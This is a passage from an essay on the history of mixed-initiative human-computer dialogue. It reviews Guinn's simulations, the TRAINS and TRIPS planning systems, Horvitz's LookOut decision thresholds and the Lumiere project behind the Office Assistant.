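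The labels are a weakness of the study. Three coders labelled about a tenth of the TRAINS91 dialogues, and Chu-Carroll and Brown measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions and lower values are unreliable.

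Chu-Carroll and Brown replied that kappa is a poor measure when one label dominates, and the figures partly support this. The manager held the task initiative in 96% of turns, so coders who labelled at random in those proportions would still agree about 92% of the time. A kappa of 0.57 then corresponds to agreement on roughly 97% of turns. But the system held the task initiative in only 4% of turns, so disagreement over 3% is large by comparison. This disagreement also makes the program's score of 99.1% hard to interpret, since the program matched one set of labels more closely than people would probably match each other.

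A different objection is that a system may not need to track initiative separately. In *Reconciling Initiative and Discourse Structure*, Strayer and Heeman divided three TRAINS conversations into segments by purpose and looked at what happened when one person contributed something substantial to a segment the other had opened. The segment then continued in 17 cases, and in 14 of them the lead went back to the person who had opened it. They concluded that a system only needs to track the purposes of a conversation, because the lead belongs to whoever opened the current segment.

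Their evidence is slight because one person did all the coding. Chu-Carroll and Brown's cue for a fulfilled obligation also covers some of these returns, including the end of an interruption. And the fact that the opener leads a segment is not enough for a system to decide whether to open the next one itself.

### Guinn's simulated detectives

Curry Guinn, who also worked at Duke, worked on how to change the lead within a conversation. In *Mechanisms for Mixed-Initiative Human-Computer Collaborative Discourse*, Guinn assigned initiative separately for each goal. A user who asks how to fix a circuit gives the computer the lead on the repair. If the computer asks how the switch is set, the user leads on that smaller goal, and if the user asks where the switch is, the computer leads on finding it. Once a goal is met, the lead returns to whoever leads on the larger goal. In Guinn's account, asking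 a question therefore hands over control of a goal, whereas in Chu-Carroll and Brown's, someone who asks for a fact keeps the dialogue initiative. They were measuring different things, and both descriptions can be true of the same question.

Guinn's principle was that when two parties both have an idea of how to reach a goal, the party more likely to succeed should lead. He tested this with pairs of computer agents investigating a murder with 22 suspects. Each agent had part of the evidence, and they had to talk to solve the case.

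An agent ranks its suspects by how well they fit what it has found out. Suppose every poisoner must have had access to the poison, and half the suspects had access. Learning that a suspect had access doubles the estimated probability that the suspect is guilty, from 1 in 22 to 1 in 11. If a motive is equally informative, Guinn's formula combines the two as 1 − (1 − 1/11)², or about 0.17. The agent cannot see its partner's evidence, so it uses an estimate of how much the partner knows about each factor to calculate how promising the partner's best suspect is likely to be.

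Guinn compared four ways of deciding who leads. "Random" picks a leader by chance whenever the agents disagree. "SingleSelection" gives the lead to the more knowledgeable agent for the whole conversation. "Continuous" compares the agents' best remaining candidates again after each failure, so the lead can change. "Oracle" uses an all-knowing referee and sets an upper limit on any method's performance. In a mathematical analysis, Continuous searched 40% fewer possibilities on average than Random and did 15 to 20% better than SingleSelection.

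In 5,008 simulated conversations, Continuous averaged 44.5 seconds, 26.7 utterances and 3.4 suspects examined, compared with 82.4 seconds, 39.9 utterances and 6.2 suspects for Random. In one of these conversations, the agents, Holmes and Watson, propose different suspects. Watson has established two incriminating facts about his suspect, and Holmes has established three about his. With Holmes's three facts, Watson can complete the proof against Holmes's suspect.

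The reported simulations did not include SingleSelection, so they show only that choosing a leader sensibly beats choosing one at random. The evidence that letting the leader change works better than choosing one good leader at the start comes from the mathematical analysis. That advantage may also depend on the task. *Exploring Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Using Computer Dialogue Simulation* (Ishizaki, Crocker and Mellish, 1999) found that mixed initiative was not always more efficient when the task was finding a route.

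Guinn defended simulation as a way to discard bad methods with little effort before building a system for people, but accepted that the final test had to involve people. The largest difference between simulation and work with people is what the agents know about each other. A system helping a soldier repair a tank has no ready measure of what the soldier knows. Guinn proposed estimating this from rank and years of experience, then revising the estimate based on how well the soldier argues for a course of action. In *An Analysis of Initiative Selection in Collaborative Task-Oriented Discourse*, Guinn (1998) later quantified how useful such negotiation is for revising the system's model of its partner.

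### Describing conversations and prescribing them

Guinn's contribution to the 1999 essays by Allen and colleagues discussed evaluation, including test sets and measures for "descriptive versus prescriptive dialog models". A descriptive model represents how people share the lead, while a prescriptive model specifies how the parties should share it to complete the task efficiently.

Chu-Carroll and Brown's accuracy figures measure how often the program's output matched the labels, but they don't show whether the planners would have finished sooner with someone else in the lead. In the TRAINS conversations, the partner playing the system knew how long it took to ship and manufacture goods, yet in TRAINS91 that partner held the task initiative in only 4% of turns. A system that imitated those conversations perfectly would propose plans just as rarely, whether or not this helped the planners.

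Guinn's schemes are prescriptive, and he wrote in 1996 that they need not match any behaviour observed in real dialogue. They are more fairly judged by their results, but that requires deciding which results matter. In the Circuit Fix-It Shop, declarative mode took less time, but directive mode led to more repaired circuits.

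## TRAINS-95 and TRIPS: making a plan in conversation with a computer

In the TRAINS91 conversations that Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled, one person played the part of the computer. By 1995, James Allen's group at the University of Rochester had a program that could play that part in conversations with strangers. *TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) describes how the program helped a "manager" send trains to their destinations across a map of 27 cities in eastern North America. The manager could speak, type or click on the map. The researchers wanted the manager and the program to be roughly equal in the conversation while doing different jobs. The manager knew what mattered, and the program kept track of details such as bad weather and track repairs.

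### From speech to map

In the sample conversation, the manager says, "I need to get to Detroit, Syracuse, and Montreal", and the program highlights the three cities. The manager then says, "Let's send the trains from Chicago to Detroit." Several separate modules process this request in turn before a line appears on the map.

First, a speech recogniser turns the sound into words. Ferguson and colleagues used a ready-made one trained on airline bookings, with a vocabulary of about 3,000 words, including "DC3" and "Riyadh". They wanted to see whether the rest of the system could cope with a component not tailored to the task. A second module uses statistics from earlier sessions to correct typical mistakes, such as "to try" for "Detroit". A parser then identifies whether the speaker is, for example, suggesting or confirming something. If it cannot analyse the whole utterance, it pieces together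 the fragments it can. The same parser handles typing and mouse clicks.

Another module matches "Chicago" and "Detroit" to cities on the map. The next one interprets the request in light of the conversation, here as an addition to the plan, and passes it to a problem solver. The problem solver uses a route planner to find a path between the two cities, which goes through Toledo. Finally, a generator selects speech, the map or both for the answer. It draws the route, turns Toledo red and says that bad weather there will delay the trains by five hours.

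The manager replies that this is fine. The program has no information about whether speed matters, so it cannot judge whether the delay is acceptable. Its warning is an example of unsolicited reporting, the first of Allen's four levels, and leaves the decision to the manager.

Next, the manager wants to go from Atlanta to Syracuse, and the program asks for a route. The manager suggests Charleston and Pittsburgh. The program draws a route that also runs through Cincinnati and warns of construction there, so the manager asks for Charleston and Buffalo instead. The last journey, from Philadelphia to Montreal, needs no discussion. In the whole conversation, the program takes the dialogue initiative three times, with two warnings and a question. It also fills in parts of the routes, but the manager keeps the task initiative by choosing every destination and making the final decision on every route.

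### Proposing a plan early

Ferguson and colleagues derived a four-step cycle from recordings of people planning together, and built a simple version of it into the program. The journey to Syracuse goes through all four steps:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Choose a focus | The manager turns from Detroit to Syracuse. |
| Gather constraints | The manager names Atlanta as the starting point. The program asks for a route, and the manager names two cities on the way. |
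| Propose a plan as soon as possible | The program draws a complete route, which runs through Cincinnati. |
| Criticise, correct or accept | The program points out the delay at Cincinnati, and the manager asks for Buffalo instead. |

After a correction, the cycle returns to the second step, which here produces a new route. Once the manager accepts a route, the two choose a new focus.

The third step was the unusual one. Many planning programs of the time followed "least commitment", working from a rough outline towards the details and putting off each decision as long as possible. Ferguson and colleagues called their strategy "look then leap". They compared it to how a committee often starts work on a new policy with a rough draft that nobody expects to survive, because people find it easier to criticise something definite.

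The program also started with less information than a traditional planner, which receives a full description of the situation and the goal and then searches for a series of actions leading from one to the other. In TRAINS-95, delays could arise during the conversation, and the manager could reject a route without saying why or decide that a five-hour delay did not matter. Ferguson and colleagues therefore argued that even with a perfect route planner, the system would still have needed its other modules.

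They supported this with an informal analysis of one hour of conversation between people solving similar problems. Only 23% of the utterances suggested an action. Another 25% evaluated or compared options, 13% established the state of the world and 13% checked that the two had understood each other. The rest dealt with strategy, summaries and possible problems. The sample is small, but it suggests that a program that only produces plans would not help with most of such a conversation.

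The program treated unclear speech like incomplete plans: it made a guess and relied on the user to correct it. In one session, the user rejected a route from Detroit to Washington and asked to go via Cincinnati. The recogniser turned "no" into "now" and missed "Cincinnati", so the request sounded like approval of the route. But the plan had already moved the train out of Detroit, so the program concluded that the user must be correcting the route. It drew a new one that avoided the delays it had just mentioned. The guess kept the conversation going, but the user accepted the new route and forgot about Cincinnati.

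### What 80 sessions showed

The program asked for a route to Syracuse because of a limit that the sample conversation does not reveal. Ferguson and colleagues had weakened the route planner so that users would have to help it. It could plan only stretches of fewer than four hops between cities, and it chose at random among the possible paths.

Sixteen undergraduates from computer science courses tested the program, which none of them had used before. After a two-minute video, each student attempted five routing problems, and 73 of the 80 sessions ended with a successful plan. When speaking, the students took on average 68% of the time they took when typing, even though the speech recogniser was only about 75% accurate. Spoken and typed sessions produced plans of similar quality.

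Speech was less reliable, however. Each student did two problems by speech and two by keyboard, then chose either for the fifth. Twelve chose speech, so there were 44 spoken sessions and 36 typed ones. All seven failures were in spoken sessions, so 84% of those succeeded, compared with 100% of the typed ones. The faster arrangement had also led to fewer completed tasks in the Circuit Fix-It Shop.

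In four of the failures, the program proposed a poor route and misheard the student's rejection as acceptance. It then took the student's attempts to improve the route as requests to extend it, and the train ended up beyond its destination. In the other three failures, students misread what the program had done and stopped too soon.

Ferguson and colleagues suspected that 73 out of 80 was a record for untrained users of an AI planning system, but they stressed that the task was very simple. They acknowledged that a perfect planner for it would have been easy to build and could have solved each problem as soon as the manager stated the goals. The students and the program had to work together because the designers had set the task up that way. The results therefore show that people can plan by talking to a program that often misrecognizes their words, but they don't show that a person and a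 program plan better together than either does alone.

They defended the artificial weakness as a stand-in for real ones, arguing that nobody is likely to build a perfect planner for a realistic problem. This is a fair way to test the conversation. But a student can easily get around a limit of a few hops by naming a city on the way, and the gaps in a real planner may be much harder to spot or fill.

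The experiment also had no condition in which the program gave no warnings, so it cannot show how much mixing initiative contributed. And it did not include a version in which students built routes only by clicking on cities, the kind of comparison Shneiderman's side of the 1997 debate would have wanted.

### Trouble with changing a plan

Proposing a plan early works only if corrections are easy, and tests of the next version, TRAINS-96, showed that they were not. It added realistic distances and travel times and was meant to make routes easier to change. In *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation*, Stent and Allen (1997) reported testing it with 16 people. In 17 of the 64 conversations they analysed, the final plan missed at least one goal. In seven of those 17, the participant had met every goal at some point but then lost one while trying to change a route. In four others, the participant wrongly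 believed that the plan was complete.

One participant finished a problem in two minutes and spent almost seven more trying to change a route. Others asked for a change in five or six different ways, and the program rejected the requests. Stent and Allen mostly blamed faults in the modules that managed the conversation and the plan, including a bug that the group later fixed. Shneiderman had required every operation in a direct manipulation interface to be reversible. A conversational planner that proposes early needs reversibility at least as much, because users will reject many of its proposals.

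Participants also had to find routes to Scranton for as many of seven trains as possible, with no route longer than 25 hours and no track used twice. The program could tell them how long a route would take, but very few asked. Only two people met all the conditions, and Stent and Allen attributed their success to luck. Most participants had not read the instructions carefully. Some, however, had asked questions in earlier problems without being understood and had decided that the program could not answer any, so they did not take the dialogue initiative by asking, though they were still free to.

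### Evacuating Pacifica

The successor to TRAINS was TRIPS, short for The Rochester Interactive Planning System. Its best-known task was to evacuate a fictional island before a hurricane. In *The Pacifica Domain*, Ferguson and Allen (2000) describe how the manager and TRIPS must use vehicles such as trucks and helicopters to bring the population to one city, from which they can leave. The plan may have to meet limits on time and cost and allow for the weather.

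The designers chose this task partly because they could measure the quality of a plan and make the problem as hard as they liked, for example by adding people or changing the roads. People would struggle with the harder problems and TRIPS could not solve them alone, so the designers no longer had to weaken the planner to give person and system a reason to work together.

The University of Rochester's *A Comparison of TRAINS and TRIPS* (2000) lists what TRIPS, the newer system, could do. TRAINS only sent trains from city to city, while TRIPS could coordinate several vehicles carrying cargo, accounting for the length of each action and some resource limits. TRIPS showed the plan on a timeline as well as a map. A manager could ask "What if we used a helicopter instead?" and compare the two options. TRIPS could also simulate a plan many times with chance events and show the manager which events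 contributed most to its success or failure.

Ferguson and Allen (1999) describe three layers of components in *TRIPS*. The top layer handles speech, typing and graphics. In the middle layer, a "conversational agent" works out what the user means and how to reply, and a "problem-solving manager" keeps track of the task. The bottom layer contains specialised programs: a planner, a router, a scheduler, a simulator and a database of what is true at each time. If the user says "Send the truck to Delta" and there are two trucks, the problem-solving manager may find that one is already in Delta and infer that the user means the other.

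Many requests are harder to interpret than this. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*, Allen and Ferguson discuss the question "Can we use a helicopter to get the people from Abyss?", where Abyss is a town on the island. The user may be asking whether this is possible or suggesting it. A suggestion could introduce a new goal, add a step to an unfinished solution, or replace the truck in an existing plan with a helicopter. TRIPS looks for clues such as the word "instead" and rules out readings that make no sense, such as introducing a goal already in the plan. Without such clues, it first tries to read the request as an extension of the current solution, then as a change to it, and finally as a new goal.

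### Keeping the rest of the plan still

After interpreting a request, TRIPS has to change the right part of the plan. If the user says "Send truck one to Abyss instead of Bath", it looks for a part of the plan in which truck one goes to Bath, removes that destination and adds Abyss. If going to Bath was one of the user's objectives, TRIPS changes the objective and looks for a new solution. If Bath was only part of a solution, it replaces the actions that took the truck there and repairs the rest.

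Allen and Ferguson wanted each request to change the plan as little as possible. A planner that worked out the best plan from scratch after every remark might rearrange everything, which would confuse and frustrate the user. So when the user adds something, TRIPS first tries to fit in the new actions without changing any existing ones. If that fails, it replans only the task under discussion, and it reconsiders the whole plan only as a last resort. In their experience, the first attempt was enough in the vast majority of cases.

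Under this policy, the finished plan may be worse than one the computer could have found by starting again. But the policy protects the user's share of the initiative. Someone who has settled the route from Abyss can go on to the next town without checking whether the last remark has undone the earlier work.

Untrained users had a good chance of producing a useful evacuation plan with TRIPS, but Allen and Ferguson reported that these users were generally no faster than they would be with another person who had the same information. The researchers aimed for one user with TRIPS to be faster and better than two people, and thought this feasible within five years. Users often suggested an action without mentioning its purpose, which was a major cause of failure. If TRIPS had no record that a truck was going to Abyss to evacuate people, it could not determine what had to stay the same when the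 user later changed the plan.

### The redesign of 2001

Allen, Ferguson and Stent (2001), in *An Architecture For More Realistic Conversational Systems*, admitted that TRIPS supported only a limited kind of mixed initiative. It could take the dialogue initiative to clarify or correct something, but the task initiative could not shift to it during a conversation. Although TRIPS had been presented as a collaborator, it therefore could not take over the planning from the manager.

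They traced this to the fixed sequence that TRIPS followed after each utterance from the user. It interpreted the words, decided what to do and produced a reply. Because the user's latest words determined what the system did, its own goals had little influence.

In the new design, three components run at the same time. One interprets what the user says and does, one decides how the system should behave, and one produces speech and changes to the display. They share a record of the conversation that includes whose turn it is and which questions are unanswered. The system can say "okay" while still working out its reply, or start interpreting a new remark before it has dealt with the last one.

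The component that controls the system's behaviour takes into account what the user has said, the system's own continuing goals and obligations, and events in the outside world. If a report comes in that someone has had a heart attack, for example, the system can take only the dialogue initiative by passing on the report and letting the user decide what to do. Or it can take the task initiative as well, by adopting the goal of getting the patient to hospital and starting to work on it.

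Allen and colleagues worked through an example in which the user of an emergency planning system asks "Where are the ambulances?" The system first checks whether ambulances count as resources in this task. Because they do, it takes the question as a request to find ambulances the user could send, and not as a request for the position of every ambulance it knows of. It also records that it owes the user a response. The behaviour component then has four options:

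- It can find the ambulances and answer.
- It can ask what the user meant, for instance whether to include only the type needed for the current job.
- It can say that it has failed to find them.
- It can leave the question for later because something more urgent has come up.

The system keeps its duty to respond separate from the task of finding the ambulances. Asking a clarifying question fulfils the duty, but the system still has to find the ambulances. If it postpones the user's question, it can apologise and promise to come back to it. If it has a very urgent warning, it may give it at once without apologising.

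The design let the system take the lead in the task but did not specify when it should. Allen and colleagues said the choice depends on the relative priorities of the system's goals and obligations, but gave no rule for setting those priorities. They had demonstrated a first version in August 2000 but reported no trial comparing it with the old system, so the case for the redesign still rested on argument.

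### Proposals and joint commitments

The Rochester group later tried to define more precisely what it means for a system and a user to share goals. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, Ferguson and Allen (2005) compared a conventional dialogue system to an assistant who has to be told everything. They proposed a model in which either party can suggest a goal, which becomes a joint commitment once the other accepts it.

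Their example begins with a user who says "I want to purchase an LCD projector for my class." The user could be expressing a wish, to which "OK" is a sufficient answer. The user could also be reporting something they are already doing alone, which calls for a reply like "Good luck with that." Or the user could be proposing that they and the system buy a projector together. Because the system is an assistant, it prefers the third reading where possible. If it accepts the proposal, it agrees that buying a projector is a good idea and also commits to helping until the purchase is complete.

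A good assistant would not accept every request automatically. If the user asks for a projector at nine in the morning and again at five in the afternoon, the assistant would check whether the user wants two projectors or has forgotten the first request.

The commitment also gives the system reasons to speak without being asked. Suppose that the two must agree on a budget before they can buy the projector. The system works through these possibilities in order:

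1. If the two have already agreed on a budget, there is nothing to do.
2. If the system has committed itself to a figure, it tells the user.
3. If it has a figure it would prefer, it proposes that.
4. If it thinks the user has a figure in mind, it checks.
5. Otherwise, it asks.

The user might answer "Fifteen hundred dollars." The system treats this as another proposal, which it can reject if it has information that only $1,000 is available. If it accepts, both parties are committed to the figure and the purchase can go ahead.

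The five steps differ in how much of the lead the system takes. When the system asks for the budget, it takes the dialogue initiative but lets the user choose the figure. If it proposes a figure, it takes the task initiative too. In the worked example, the system only asks, and the user may have been the one who suggested the purchase. The model allows the system to propose its own goal, but the example does not show where such a goal would come from or how a user would react.

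Ferguson and Allen (2006), in *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving*, further concluded from the idea of a joint commitment that a system has to tell its partner when it cannot do its part, and that it may try to do the partner's part if this seems necessary. Either party can reopen the division of work at any time. They did not program a separate rule for passing the initiative back and forth, because they expected it to shift as each party pursued what it still needed to know or do. A designer can adjust how much initiative the system takes by changing how much of the required knowledge it starts with, since a system that knows less has to ask more.

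That is an indirect way to control a system, since its knowledge also affects how well it does the work. Ferguson and Allen had implemented everything their example required, though parts of the prototype did not yet match the latest version of the model. They called evaluation an important area for further work and said it is hard partly because users are unpredictable.

### Is conversation the only suitable interface?

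In the same article, Ferguson and Allen argued for spoken language as the way to work with a reasonably intelligent system: "we can't see any other interface being both flexible enough and expressive enough". They argued that speech is efficient and needs little or no training, and that studying it reveals most about how people work together.

In *An approach to visual interaction in mixed-initiative planning*, Pegram, St. Amant and Riedl (1999) had already questioned this way of thinking. They noted that research on mixed-initiative systems had come to treat all interaction as a kind of dialogue, as TRAINS did when it sent mouse clicks through its parser. They accepted that this had worked well and gave designers a single framework for speech, typing and graphics. But they thought it left open whether using a computer is better understood as a conversation or as action in an environment.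 A well-designed environment can guide people without words, by making some actions look easier than others.

They were developing VID, a system in which a person and a planning program share control of a camera in a three-dimensional scene. The example task is a game of capture the flag. To suggest an attack, the program moves the camera to show the user the attacking unit, its target and any units in between. Leaving something out of view implies that it is irrelevant, and moving the camera fast suggests that the attack should be quick. If the attacker is too weak, the program zooms in and lines up the two opposing units so that the user can compare their strength. It then moves the camera to show a second unit joining the attack.

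The program can take the lead without speaking, by moving the camera. The user can take it back at any time with the camera controls, and the program does not move the camera while the user is using them. It must still show the user any change it makes to the plan. Maes's idea of highlighting promising films in FilmFinder was a simpler version of the same approach.

VID was a prototype, and Pegram and colleagues had no results from users. They had not yet connected the planner to the display, so a separate module produced the example scenes. They did not want to replace language altogether, since VID gave users no direct way to ask a question and it was unclear how pictures could be used to reason about time.

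Ferguson and Allen accepted that their model could work with other interfaces on two conditions, so their position was less absolute than the sentence about flexibility suggests. The interface must explicitly describe to the system what the user can see and what it means, and each user action must have a meaning the system can reason about. Dragging a truck to Abyss would then count as a proposal, just as saying "send the truck to Abyss" does. On these terms, the essential part of collaboration is a shared, explicit record of goals and proposals, and speech is one way to add to it.

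Neither side had compared a conversational planner with a good visual one on the same task. Their systems suggest that which works better depends on who is taking the lead and for what purpose. A user with a goal the designers did not foresee will find it easier to state that goal than to look for a button. A program can often point out a delay or propose a route faster on a map, and TRAINS-95 did both by drawing. TRIPS could handle the question "What if we went along the coast?", which is easy to ask in words but much easier to answer with a picture.

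### Taking turns

People also have to manage who speaks when in a conversation, a practical difficulty they don't have with a map. Until the redesign, TRIPS enforced strict turns, which Allen and colleagues thought made the interaction stilted and would distract users from the problem they were trying to solve. They illustrated what strict turns left out with recordings of pairs of people planning for emergencies in Monroe County, New York.

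In one recording, one person lists blocked roads and the other says "okay" or "mm-hm" after each, sometimes while the first is still speaking. In another passage, someone answers a question with an immediate "okay", smacks their lips, pauses to think and then gives the information. A system that must work out its answer before making a sound cannot do this. Chu-Carroll and Brown treated silence at the end of an utterance as a sign that the hearer should take the lead, but the pause here shows that this cue is unreliable, because the speaker has already signalled that an answer is coming.

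Interruptions are more complicated. One speaker says that a worker is going to deal with a fallen tree, and as the other begins to reply, the first adds that the worker will be finished in forty minutes. The listener has to recognise this as part of the same remark, keep the reply in mind and perhaps revise it to take account of the new information. Allen and colleagues pointed out that this takes more than "barge-in", a feature that lets a caller cut off a recorded voice.

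The redesigned TRIPS was built to allow such exchanges, but at first it still relied on a button that the user pressed to take the turn and released to give it up. The group planned to move to an always-open microphone and expected the system would then need much better ways of recognising when a turn had ended.

Speech models from 2025 and 2026 that listen while they speak make the button unnecessary. A user can murmur "mm-hm" without stopping the system, or add the forty minutes while it is replying, and the system can adjust its reply. This deals with the stiffness that Allen and colleagues complained of, but the system still has to work out whether someone who speaks over it is agreeing, adding a detail or taking over the plan.

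Better listening also helps with only one of the three influences on the system's behaviour in the 2001 design, the user's words. Suppose a user asks whether a road is clear just as a report arrives that a tree has fallen on someone. A speech model can interrupt the exchange to mention the report only if its designers have connected it to the source of those reports and designed it to treat an injured person as more urgent than the question.

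## LookOut: deciding whether to act, ask or stay silent

The 2001 redesign of TRIPS allowed the system to take the lead in a task but included no rule for when it should. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had already published such a rule for a much smaller decision. His program LookOut, an add-on to the email and calendar software Microsoft Outlook, estimated whether someone reading an email would want help adding a meeting to their calendar. Horvitz presented it at the CHI conference in May 1999, two years after Shneiderman and Maes debated there.

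### From an email to an appointment

Suppose a colleague writes on Monday, "Can we grab lunch tomorrow to go over the budget?", and the user opens the message on Tuesday morning. LookOut, as Horvitz describes it, would first use a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to estimate from the text the probability, p, that the user wants the calendar. Horvitz initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling and half not.

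Depending on p, LookOut does nothing, asks the user or acts. If it acts, it searches the text for a date and time. It counts from the day the colleague wrote, so "tomorrow" means Tuesday, and it assumes a typical time for phrases like "grab lunch". It then opens the calendar, fills in an appointment and leaves it for the user to correct and save. If it cannot work out a day and time, it shows the most relevant day, week or month instead.

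Going ahead therefore carries fairly little risk. The user still decides whether to save the appointment, so a wrong guess wastes a few seconds and causes some irritation.

Users could choose how LookOut approached them. In manual mode it ran only when they clicked its icon, though they could set it to show a red check mark on the icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in. In another mode it opened windows by itself. It could also appear as an animated character, which Horvitz wanted to behave like a courteous butler. The character spoke and listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away". If the user did not answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when p was high, or when the microphone picked up a "hmmm".

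### What the twelve principles are for

Horvitz's first principle is that an automated service should offer real value beyond what users can easily do by hand. LookOut saves users from opening the calendar, finding the day and typing in the details, and even when it guesses wrong, it usually leaves them near the right place in the calendar.

Four principles cover a system's decision to step in. Designers should treat the user's goal as uncertain, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, consider what the user is paying attention to, and let the system ask a question when the answer would settle an important doubt.

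Another four principles limit the damage from wrong guesses, which Horvitz expected any such system to make. Three address Shneiderman's complaints: users should have direct control, the system should do less when it is unsure, and users should be able to refine its results. For example, when LookOut is unsure of a meeting's time, it shows the calendar for the week instead of guessing an hour. The fourth is that unwanted offers should be easy to reject or ignore. TRAINS-95 also relied on users' corrections, but it proposed a route as soon as it could, whereas LookOut first checks whether a proposal is worthwhile.

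The remaining three are about working together over time. The system should be polite, remember recent exchanges so that users can refer back to them, and keep learning what its users want.

### Deriving the rule

Horvitz based the decision on expected utility, which is the value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Let G mean that the user has the goal of scheduling, A that the system acts and D that it opens a dialogue by asking. The symbol ¬ means "not". Each combination gets a utility from 0 to 1, according to how good it is for the user. Horvitz gave the rule in general form, so the numbers here are only an illustration:

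| | User wants to schedule (G) | User does not (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Act (A) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wait (¬A) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ask (D) | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Asking whether to open the calendar is slightly worse than opening it immediately if the user wants it, because they have to answer, but it is less of a nuisance than an unwanted calendar covering the email.

Leaving questions aside for now, the two expected utilities are:

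- Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)
- Waiting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Acting is better when the first is larger. Moving the terms with p to one side and those with 1 − p to the other gives:

p × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] > (1 − p) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The first bracket is the benefit of giving help that the user wants, and the second is the cost of giving help that the user does not want. As long as both are positive, solving for p gives the threshold:

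p > [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}

The system should act when p exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. Here the loss is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the gain is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the threshold is 0.7/1.4, or 1/2.

LookOut's third option is to ask. With the numbers in the table, acting is worth 0.2 + 0.8p, waiting 0.9 − 0.6p and asking 0.7 + 0.1p. Asking and waiting are equally good when 0.7p = 0.2, or p = 2/7, and acting and asking are equally good when 0.7p = 0.5, or p = 5/7. LookOut should therefore wait when p is below about 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 71%, and act when it is higher.

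Asking helps most at p = 1/2, where it is worth 0.75 and acting and waiting are each worth 0.6. If questions irritated users so much that asking was worth less than 0.6 at that point, the system should never ask.

The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz's main example is a user deeply absorbed in another task, whom an unwanted calendar would disturb more. If u(A,¬G) falls from 0.2 to 0, the expected utility of acting is p, and acting is better than asking when p exceeds 7/9, or about 78%. A larger screen lowers the threshold for acting, because the calendar covers less of what the user is looking at. The threshold is also lower when users are in a hurry, because missing a chance to help them is worse.

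However, a question also disturbs someone who is concentrating, so changing only one number can mislead. Suppose that u(D,¬G) falls as well, from 0.7 to 0.4. Asking is then worth 0.4 + 0.4p, and it is the best option only when p is between 50% and 67%. The system stays silent more often, as it should. But because asking is now worth less, the system acts without asking from 67%, which is lower than the 71% for a user who isn't busy. Few designers would want that result, and they could easily miss it if they considered only how much an action disturbs the user.

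### Choosing the moment and learning from use

Even a welcome offer can come too early, while the user is still reading. Horvitz therefore recorded how long several users looked at a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. The delay grew with message length along an S-shaped curve, rising slowly for short messages, then faster, then levelling off for long ones. He published a graph of sample data from one user, with axes running up to 2,500 bytes of text and ten seconds of delay.

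LookOut used a standard curve of this kind to delay its offers. It could also fit a curve to one person's habits or wait a fixed time that the user chose. Horvitz noted that a designer could instead make the utilities depend on time, so that opening the calendar two seconds into a long message would be worth less than opening it after eight seconds.

The recordings show when people asked for the service, which is only indirect evidence of when they would accept an offer. Iqbal and Bailey tested the timing of interruptions more directly and found that holding notifications until a break between tasks can reduce frustration and speed up people's reactions (cited in Ferreira, 2026, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*).

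LookOut also kept collecting examples for its classifier. If the calendar or the scheduling service was used within a set time after the user read a message, LookOut saved that message as relevant. Users could set a schedule for retraining both the classifier and the timing model. Collecting examples automatically spared users the work of labelling messages, but the labels could be wrong, because someone might open the calendar for an unrelated reason, or read an invitation and write the date in a paper diary.

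Horvitz did not report how often the classifier was right, or any controlled test of whether people with LookOut scheduled meetings faster or made fewer mistakes than people without it. The case for LookOut therefore depends on the reasoning behind it and the steps it could save.

### Lumiere: guessing when someone needs help

Before LookOut, Horvitz had worked on Lumiere, a research project that began in 1993 and contributed to the widely disliked animated paperclip in Microsoft Office. *The Lumière Project*, by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998), describes a study in which people worked on tasks in the spreadsheet program Excel while Excel experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The participants believed that an experimental help system was watching them.

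The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes understood only after being confused for a while. Bad advice caused problems because people took it seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental, and many began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts then saw them using those features, concluded that they had guessed right and gave more of the same advice. With practice the experts became more cautious, phrasing their advice as "if you are trying to do x" and breaking it into small steps.

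Any program that learns from what users do after it steps in has the same problem. If LookOut opens the calendar and the user looks around in it for a while, that is weak evidence that the user wanted it opened.

The Lumiere prototype for Excel looked for signs the experts had used, such as searching through several menus, undoing an action or pausing after a burst of activity. A pause alone is ambiguous, because the person may be stuck or distracted. Lumiere combined it with other evidence using a Bayesian network, a model of how causes make observations more or less likely. A recent search through the menus, for instance, made it more likely that the person was stuck. Older actions counted for less, and experts gave some of them a "half-life" measured in the number of actions since.

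The prototype used this evidence to estimate which of about 40 problems the user might have and, separately, how likely the user was to want help at that moment. When that likelihood passed a threshold the user had set, the prototype opened a small window. In one example, the window appeared after someone had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused.

The window left users free to keep typing. Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes its "volume control", which users could slide towards "bother me less" or "bother me more". If they ignored the window, it displayed "Sorry for the Bother" and closed. It did not make the offer again until the most likely topics had changed.

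### What Microsoft shipped

The Office Assistant came out with Office 97 in January 1997. Horvitz and colleagues list many differences between it and their prototype:

| | Lumiere prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each program, modelled less deeply |
| The user's skills | A lasting profile | No lasting profile and no estimate of skill |
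| The user's actions | Combinations of actions over time | A small set of simple, recent actions |
| A typed question | Interpreted together with recent actions | Interpreted separately from them |
| Unrequested help | Offered when the estimated need passed the user's threshold | Not based on the estimated need |

The Bayesian part of the Assistant worked only when users asked for help. The Office team used a simpler set of rules to make the character appear with tips. Horvitz wrote that his group had worried this plan might distract people. Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997) describes the periodic tips as "essentially randomly generated".

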